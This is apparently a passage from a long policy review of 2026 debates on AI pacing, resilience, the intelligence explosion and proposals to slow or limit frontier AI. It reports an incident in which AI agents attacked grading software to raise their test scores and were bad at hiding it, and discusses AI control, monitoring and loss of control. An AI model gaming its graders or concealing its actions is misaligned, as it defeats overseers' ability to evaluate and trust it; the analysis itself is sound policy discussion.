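The rest of their policy is resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb a harm and recover. Most of the measures they propose, such as early-warning systems and technical expertise in government, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that others would not. For example, releasing powerful models openly, so that anyone can download and run them, helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

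They make that trade because they think the alternative, nonproliferation, leaves society more fragile. Nonproliferation means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through export controls, licences or a ban on open models. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would have to enforce the limits ever more harshly. If safety depends on keeping a model secret, a single theft defeats it. Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. A model that won't look for software flaws can't help the engineer who has to fix them, while a determined attacker can train one that will.

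Their other objection is that restrictions leave everyone dependent on a few suppliers, as in the 2000s, when worms spread across the world's many Windows computers. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI models, and each model has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that would shut down every hospital using it. If all the hospitals use the same model, there is a 5% chance each year that all 100 close together. If they split evenly among ten models with unrelated flaws, that chance falls to about one in ten trillion (0.05 to the tenth power), although the expected number of closures is five a year in both cases.

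The same arithmetic favours restriction when the danger is misuse, because a criminal needs only one model that can be turned into a weapon. If each of ten models independently has a 5% chance of being usable this way, the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The case for restriction therefore depends heavily on which danger a government has in mind and whether defenders gain as much from an open model as attackers do.

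Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about bioweapons is already online and that governments should restrict dangerous materials and equipment rather than AI models. Restricting materials and equipment is sensible, but restricting models could still help, because an AI system that corrects a novice's mistakes may be more dangerous than a web page.

They think institutions can absorb AI if people first do a great deal of work to improve them, and they do not claim that society is ready for a catastrophe. Their essay repeats the long-standing complaint that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics, and it describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. They were no more optimistic in November 2026, when *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation, called resilience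 "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risk, and said that institutions needed serious reform.

### The critics

Several critics object to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting that AI could eventually replace people in much of what they do, and suggests that such a future needs another name. *AI is not normal technology*, on the forum LessWrong, grants that the original essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that slow change can still be profound and that AI might alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The writer Audrey Watters also objects to the label, in a series of talks critical of AI in education. *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) treats it as rhetoric.

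Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would not convey their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history. Their thesis is only that a long chain of causes connects a more capable model to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it. They granted that this might sound "almost tautological". This answers the complaint about the name but weakens their argument, because their conclusion that people need not worry so much about the speed of AI development is not a tautology.

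The most detailed opposition comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by Scott Alexander, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough. Alexander relies heavily on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happened, the gap between invention and adoption, which lasted decades in the past, might be much shorter.

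Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that improving an AI system's design does not remove obstacles outside the system. An AI system that doubles its own ability still has to wait for a drug trial, a building permit or a change in the law. This argument is persuasive about the benefits of AI, most of which require somebody's cooperation, but less so about the harms. For example, a system that breaks into computers does not have to wait for its victims to adopt AI.

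### The predictions in 2026

The guide described benefits and risks as "realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The Hugging Face breach contradicted this, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged in September that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, because they had given too little weight to its jaggedness, the tendency to be far better at some tasks than at others.

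Their confidence in control has fallen too. In 2025 they thought that controlling AI without aligning it did not "even seem particularly hard". A year later they wrote that control was not a solved problem, and that it would keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invested enough in it. They still think that known methods would have prevented the breach, and that extra money would do more good in control than in alignment. The essay had also expected AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity. They now find it plausible that attackers will gain the advantage, and they want urgent action even though they are not certain.

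Kapoor and Narayanan claim one successful prediction, which was continuity, meaning that dangerous behaviour would appear while it was still fairly harmless. The agents in the 2026 incidents were indeed far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is real evidence for gradual progress, but the sample is biased because agents that hide their actions well are less likely to appear in a list of known incidents.

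The essay's account of programming is out of date. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI's effect on real-world software engineering appeared modest. *AI Has Started Building AI* (2026), a June blog post, cites Anthropic's figures that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's production code and that each engineer produces about eight times as much code as two years earlier. More code does not necessarily mean more useful software, and an AI company is bound to be an early adopter. Still, the way these skilled engineers work changed in about two years rather than decades. In July Narayanan said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, and that his own profession was having to adapt before lawyers or journalists.

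Programming also supports the essay's prediction that people would spend more of their working time telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. The same blog post concludes that writing code now takes almost no effort and that the hard part is judging what is right. Narayanan and Kapoor can also point out that their theory predicts rapid adoption in programming, because code is easy to test and undo. Hospitals and courts are a better test of their claim that adoption will take decades.

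It is too early to judge that claim, because the essay appeared only 20 months ago. The evidence in the guide suggests that people were slow to use AI for difficult work, but it is already old. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But use of the thinking models rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, in GPT-5. Poor product design can therefore slow adoption, as deep habits can. In November, Kapoor and colleagues listed the pace of adoption among the subjects on which society still needs evidence.

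The predictions about forecasting and persuasion are harder to score than they look. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how accurate anyone's forecasts can be, and that good human teams are already close to that limit. Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savanna, where nothing rewarded estimating probabilities accurately, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit. The guide answers that human ability depends on tools, including AI, not just biology.

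That answer is reasonable, but it makes the prediction very hard to refute, because any improvement in AI may also improve the human team. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If an AI system scored 0.15 over a few hundred questions and a team scored 0.16, the two sides could argue over whether the difference was meaningful unless they had agreed beforehand on the margin and the team's tools. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their predictions needed more precise terms.

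The prediction that AI will be no better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests is also hard to test ethically. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly complain that many experiments ask too little of the participants. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, one test was whether a model could get people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do anyway. But a proper test would ask people to do themselves real harm, and no ethics committee should approve it. The guide mentions that "AI psychosis", in which flattering chatbots appear to feed users' delusions, took most observers by surprise. This shows that chatbots can influence some people to their detriment, but not that they do it better than a skilled fraudster.

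Self-improvement matters more to the position than any of these. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that their framework would hold unless a discontinuity such as self-improvement intervened. Kapoor and colleagues have since begun to test for it by asking AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents wrote. Amodei's report that AI had become the main driver of faster progress at the frontier could still be right, because much AI research consists of programming and experiments with easily checked results, and AI has improved rapidly on such tasks, as Kapoor and colleagues note. Agents could therefore speed up the work a great deal before they could write a good paper alone.

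Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that if they turn out to be wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". Their 2025 essay therefore advised policymakers to be ready to change course if AI did not develop as the pair expected.

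## The case for preparing institutions now

A government that plans to change course if AI turns out to be abnormal will need time. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, doubt it would have enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), they define an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise in the thinking that AI systems do, until it far exceeds what all humans can do together. They argue that AI capable of doing research could fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years. Legislatures, courts and treaties would not speed up to match, so people would have to prepare them beforehand.

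### The arithmetic of the speed-up

The argument starts from trends in early 2025, when the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these let AI companies run about 25 times as much AI of the same quality each year as the year before, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

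Growth like this is easy to overlook while AI does little research. If AI systems contribute 0.01% as much as human researchers now, they will contribute 0.25% as much after one year, about 6% after two, and 156% after three. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and perhaps within one.

They then estimate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade, using a standard economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and people who work on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. In this model, total effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Human effort growing at 4% a year would take over 160 years to grow that much.

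| | Growth each year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers alone | 4% | 1.5-fold |
| Needed for a century of progress in a decade | about 1.9-fold | 600-fold |
| AI after matching humans, conservative scenario | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| AI after matching humans, aggressive scenario | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up their training runs, other improvements slow by about 30%, and AI does not speed up its own development. The aggressive scenario includes recursive self-improvement, or a "software feedback loop", which keeps accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles performance. The authors give this a roughly even chance.

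The conservative figure is so far above what the argument needs that the exact trends hardly matter. A later passage puts the low end at ten billion-fold, which does not match the paper's own table, but the argument works with the lower number. The argument is weaker on whether thinking can replace everything else that research requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply the effort needed by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. They assume this factor rather than estimate it, and extra thinking may not help at all if the experiments take too long.

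If a research project spends 90% of its time on thinking and 10% on waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinkers would finish it at most ten times sooner. If waiting takes 30% of the time, the limit is about 3.3 times. A tenfold speed-up therefore requires that experiments take up no more than a tenth of the time, or that AI makes many of them unnecessary. The authors expect AI to replace many experiments by using simulations, reusing old data and designing better experiments. They add that average progress could still reach a century's worth even if medicine stood still, because mathematics and computer science would advance so far. But much of what they want institutions to prepare for is physical, such as drone armies and asteroid mines, and progress mostly in mathematics and software would not produce it. They expect robots to close this gap eventually.

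Amodei's report that AI now drives progress at the frontier supports the first step of the argument but provides little evidence about drug trials or factories.

### Institutions that would not keep up

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem by imagining the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

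Even that example understates the problem, because it speeds up people as well as technology. In an intelligence explosion, technology would accelerate while officials still needed the usual time to read, debate, meet and sleep. The authors compare this to living through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes in a footnote that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Yet the agency authorised the vaccine within a year of the virus's discovery. It could do so because it already had scientists, legal powers and an emergency procedure. An agency that had to be set up first would have taken much longer.

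Amodei writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He also admits that legislatures often have good reasons to be slow, since governments have grave powers, and that it was hard to design the right policies before anyone knew what AI's effects would be.

### What institutions would have to decide

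The paper uses the term "grand challenges" for developments that could make the future much better or worse, depending on how people handle them. It lists about ten kinds. One is loss of control to AI systems, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cover only briefly because others have written so much about it. Most of the rest would exist even if AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted.

Dictators today, for example, depend on soldiers, police and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, such as to shoot at a crowd. An army of drones and robots built to obey would remove that check, and could make it easier for an elected leader to stay in power illegally. Someone would have to decide in advance what a military AI system should do if a president gave it an order that might violate the constitution, and how likely a violation must be before it refuses.

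New weapons would also spread. AI could reduce the skill and money needed to engineer a pathogen. Drones can already be as small as a bumblebee, and by one estimate, a large aircraft hangar could hold one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth. Attacking with drones is currently much cheaper than defending against them.

AI systems that might have feelings raise stranger questions. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, and companies would have commercial reasons to make some systems seem human and to train others to deny that they have any interests. Giving such systems rights could prevent cruelty, but if every copy could vote, the system that copied itself fastest would gain most of the political power.

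Countries or companies might also race to claim resources in space. Russia increased its territory about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and still benefits from that land. The first country to mine asteroids on a large scale could gain a similar advantage without using force.

These decisions would be hard to reverse because the winners could use what they gained to defend it. The decisions would also come close together, leaving little time to learn from one before making the next.

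### Leaving the problems to later AI

One objection to preparing institutions now is that a superintelligent system could handle these problems better than today's officials. Preparations for asteroid mining, for example, would be wasted if the system turned against people, and unnecessary if it did what they wanted, because they could ask it for a good space treaty. On this view, the only job for now is to make sure that the system does what people want.

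MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for later AI to solve. There is little point in hiring thousands of chemists to search for drugs if AI will soon do it much faster. But other problems would arise before the AI that could help solve them. A general who wants to seize power needs only AI that can help with a coup, which may exist years before AI that could design a better constitution. Once the general controls the later system too, nobody else can use it to restore democracy.

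This part of their answer is convincing, and computer security provides a milder example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit serious software flaws, when no one had a superintelligent system to deal with the consequences. The same abilities help defenders, but engineers still have to install the repairs. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, makes a similar point about the armed forces in *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview. He thinks waiting for a "messianic" AI is a strategic error when uneven advances already call for a response.

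Some opportunities to prepare also close early. Treaties take years to negotiate, and officials elected today may still be in office when decisions about advanced AI are due. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Their most original argument is that some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence, because the winner would have no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits with the other. A country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, because losing would be so terrible.

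The deal depends on what each country believes about its chances of winning. Suppose that each values a share of the future at the square root of its size, so that the first tenth is worth much more to it than the last. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything would then accept as little as 4% for certain, because √0.04 = 0.2. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would accept 64%. These minimums add up to 68%, which leaves 32% to bargain over. But if both countries think they have an 80% chance, each will demand at least 64%, and no deal can satisfy them both.

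Such confidence is common in Washington, where Trump already believes that the United States is about a year ahead. In a letter about talks with Beijing in May 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) described calls for an AI "grand bargain" with China as naive and recommended a narrower agenda. Enforcement is even harder, because the losing country would have to trust a promise that the winner could now ignore. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that credible promises would be very difficult to make. They suggest that AI could help, but that means relying partly on later AI, which they warn against.

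The argument for preparing now works better within a country, where courts and elections already exist. Most politicians today would support rules against using an AI-controlled army to seize power, because any of them could be on the losing side. They may be less willing to support such rules once one party controls such an army.

### The security version

A person can think that governments must prepare now without expecting a century of progress in a decade. On 4 May 2026, The New York Times published *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.*, by Dean Ball, the main staff writer of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden. They wrote that AI posed "immediate risks to national security" and would overwhelm a "distracted and sclerotic" government that did not change course.

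AI Law Wiki's *News Ball Buchanan Bipartisan AI Security May 2026* (2026) reports a call for tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips and for mandatory safety audits of frontier models. Independent experts would check AI companies' safety claims under government oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains that many of the relevant details should remain confidential, so an auditor examines them in private and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on, as auditors do in other industries.

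Ball and Buchanan's case depends mainly on two claims: that AI can already help attackers do serious damage, and that the government lacks the knowledge to respond. They also expect AI to help researchers design better AI, but their case depends less on this. Supporting the second claim, a November report from the think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". On the right, America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* also calls for resilience to known and unknown AI-enabled threats.

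The agreement between the parties is less independent than it looks. Buchanan advises Anthropic, as the op-ed disclosed, and by June Ball was about to join OpenAI. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* calls the op-ed a corporate memo because its main example of danger was Anthropic's own announcement that Mythos had found "thousands of critical vulnerabilities". The article also argues that large companies can easily pay for audits that would crush a seven-engineer team in Austin, and that most qualified auditors would come from the companies being audited or from groups they fund.

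The complaint about small companies is fair if the rules cover everyone, but an audit requirement can exempt companies that do not train frontier models, and a team of seven is unlikely to train one. The shortage of independent auditors is a more serious problem, but it is also a reason to start training them early. A government that waits for an emergency will have to hire whoever is available, and most of those people will already work for AI companies.

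NonZero Newsletter criticises Buchanan and other security specialists for showing little interest in cooperation with China, even though dangerous AI, like a pandemic, threatens both countries. Tighter chip controls may be justified, but they would make it harder to reach the bargain that MacAskill and Moorhouse want.

### If progress is slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the intelligence explosion may never happen. AI might turn out to be only as important as the personal computer or the internet. They reply that much preparation costs little, and that it is too late to buy home insurance when smoke is coming under the kitchen door. (The question of how long to wait for clearer evidence comes up in the dispute over delay.)

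A no-regret measure is a preparation that is useful in many futures and does little harm in the rest. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example. DNA manufacturers check whether a customer is ordering part of a dangerous pathogen, and this screening would be worthwhile even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Christine Wormuth, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes screening as one of the most actionable steps.

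A measure's benefit under slow AI progress can determine whether it is worth funding, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a measure costs $10 million and brings $100 million of benefit if progress is explosive and $8 million if it is slow. It is worth funding if the chance of explosive progress is above about 2%. If it brought no benefit under slow progress, that chance would have to be above 10%. A sceptic who puts the chance at 5% should therefore fund the measure only in the first case.

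MacAskill and Moorhouse propose some measures that would help a government under almost any conditions, such as training civil servants to use AI and raising salaries for technical experts. Others, such as rules about settling other star systems, would be of little use if AI progress stalled. They would also consider speeding up some AI progress now, so that the intelligence explosion starts earlier but is more gradual. A government could regret this, because if an earlier start did not make the explosion more gradual, it would only bring the danger closer.

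Their list is also too long. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend prioritizing problems that will arrive before superintelligent AI can help, or whose best solutions will soon become impossible. This rule is sensible, but they apply it to eight of their ten categories, which leaves a minister with almost as many priorities as before. They have a good reason to look at the problems together, though. Merging all advanced AI development into one project, for instance, might end a reckless race between companies but give enormous power to whoever ran it. A research institute can study all of these connections, but a small government office would do better to start with the measures that are useful anyway.

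### Powers open to abuse

Preparing institutions usually means giving officials more authority, which they may use for other purposes. Thierer (2026) writes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution eventually brings demands for far-reaching political control in the name of safety and other goals. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* raises the concern that officials who review models before release might look for answers that contradict government policy and demand their removal.

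The government's treatment of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 made this worry more concrete. Fable was the most capable model Anthropic had released to the public. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* recounts that the government ordered the company to cut off access days after the launch, citing national security. Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence. There was no neutral body to settle the dispute.

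Ball thinks that earlier neglect led to this overreaction. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay published that month on the blog Hyperdimensional, he recalls that a draft executive order seven months earlier had called catastrophic AI risk a "purely speculative suspicion". When Mythos changed officials' minds, they had no safety standard to apply and few experts who could write one. They had hired a new head of the agency that tests AI models and dismissed him within days. Ball argues that the supposedly voluntary testing programme had turned into a licensing system in which no company could find out how to get a licence. He also warns that limiting the best models to a few powerful organisations, including the government, is incompatible with a democratic republic.

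Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, agrees that the White House changed its position abruptly after months of dismissing these concerns. The episode therefore supports preparation more than inaction, because the government acted arbitrarily before Congress had passed any law on frontier AI safety. A published standard and a right to see the evidence would have restrained officials as well as Anthropic. Londono (2026), defending free speech in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, points out that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. He wants rules for that power as urgently as rules for the companies.

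Even good rules would not remove the danger. Ball's plan would have the government license private auditors, so an administration could pressure an auditor by threatening to take away its licence. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to "empower responsible actors" in politics and business, but every faction thinks its own leaders are the responsible ones. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern about governing AI was that society would lock itself into a bad arrangement and so bring about the future it had wanted to avoid.

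## The case for slowing AI until institutions catch up

A society can also avoid a bad arrangement by giving itself longer to choose. Some people think that no amount of effort will get institutions ready at the present pace of AI development, so development has to slow down. Sam Altman came close to this view after the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden".

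Some proposals for slowing AI would add weeks or months between generations of models, while others would cap what AI can do or stop its development altogether.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

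METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from other developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the scores would have risen about 1.2 times as fast as before without that help.

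The benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to messier work. Readers also cannot check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant speed-up in its own work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of model ability had risen steadily, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of the code. The company attributed one unusually strong model to extra computing power and investment. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a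 senior DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Both accounts could be true, since they describe different companies and use different indexes. DeepMind's 88% also doesn't measure speed, because a programmer who guides ten AI agents may contribute to every change and still finish far more of them. METR agrees that people remain essential, having found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

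Some sceptics doubt that any of this is alarming. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says that AI writing more of Anthropic's code suggests only that the technology is helpful. METR's estimate partly addresses this objection because it is based on how good the models are, not how much code they write.

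If a legislature takes three years to pass a law, AI would advance in that time by three years' worth at the steady rate in DeepMind's account, and by almost six at the rate in Anthropic's. But many institutions already could not keep up with three years of progress at the old rate, so the case for slowing down does not depend entirely on METR being right.

### Waiting periods and the power to block training

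The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were not asking for a slower pace now. This is a request for preparedness, and a government could grant it without delaying any model.

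In June, Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the release of an unsafe model "should be blocked or reversed". A power over releases would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released the agents. His November plan would let the government intervene earlier, by blocking risky training, and would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. He would make the federal law a minimum standard, so that states with laws already in force could go further.

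The plan also includes what Amodei calls a speed limit. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. The proposed legal wait is 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

To illustrate the effect of a wait with invented figures, suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation of AI with the help of the last, and self-improvement later cuts this to 20 days. The table gives the company's pace as a share of its pace without a wait.

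| Wait | Pace if a generation takes 120 days | Pace if a generation takes 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 90% | 59% |
| 60 days | 67% | 25% |
| 90 days | 57% | 18% |

A wait therefore matters most when progress is explosive, which is when people would most want one. The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working in the meantime. A company might also improve its models in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Lorica asks what would count as AI-driven self-improvement, and a law would have to settle that. For example, if an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in the software that prepares training data, it is hard to say whether the model has helped build its successor.

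A sixty-day wait is long enough for evaluators to test a model but not for a hospital to replace its old software. Institutions outside the AI industry would benefit only if such waits together slowed AI progress greatly over several years.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

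Their reason differs from the usual fear that an AI system will have the wrong goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, something vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Waiting would not help with that, since a system that arrives slowly can still be incomprehensible.

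OpenAI suggests using perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same uncertainty as a coin toss.

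OpenAI tests its models on private code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Over that range, the probability a model gives to a typical correct token rises from 37% to 47%. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He proposes that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026).

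Small differences on this scale matter a great deal, and companies' figures are not comparable. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 2. If one company's software treats the word as one token and the other's splits it into two, the first will report a loss of 2 per token and the second a loss of 1. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit. Each company also tests on its own code. An outside evaluator could solve both problems by giving every model the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

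The main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the reply by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Better measurement would not answer this objection. In figures from Kaplan cited by the Rupture Brief, OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. The Hugging Face breach gives this warning some support, because the agents were trying to raise their score on a test and attacked the software that graded them.

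A limit on perplexity could still slow AI considerably. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that, among downloadable models with equal perplexity, scores improved 52% as fast as at the open-model frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same were true of closed models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. By METR's estimate, that would return Anthropic to about its pace of 2024 and 2025.

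Altman and Brockman did not address the parts that are hardest to agree on: where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### A halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with present methods is unsafe on any timetable. Developers train a model and see what it does rather than choosing its goals line by line, so nobody can be confident that a superintelligent system would want what its makers intended. If it wanted something else, people would have no chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on work towards superintelligence, with international monitoring of large collections of AI chips. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, also wants a treaty, but would let training of the most powerful models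 resume once developers knew how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control.

A halt would require much more from governments than a waiting period would. The United States and China would both have to join, cap the size of training runs, track chips and inspect data centres. Even this would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If better methods doubled each chip's effective output every year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of eight times as much computing after three years. Governments would therefore have to restrict some research too, which would be harder to enforce because a few researchers are much easier to hide than a data centre.

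In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that they couldn't, so much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether present methods can produce safe AI. His worry about delay is also personal, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Any slowdown could cause similar deaths, though an indefinite halt would probably cause many more than a 60-day wait.

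A halt would let institutions such as courts and hospitals prepare for the AI that already exists, without having to guess what the next model will do.

### Who benefits from a slowdown

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is the most common objection to pacing. Large companies can influence the rules and pay for compliance more easily than small ones, and a slower race helps whoever is ahead. People who want stricter regulation than Sacks share this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning.

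Anthropic's Policy on the AI Exponential would exempt most start-ups. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. But this exemption does not answer Karpf, because the rules would still bind the few rivals large enough to overtake Anthropic, and if all these companies slowed equally, the leader would stay ahead.

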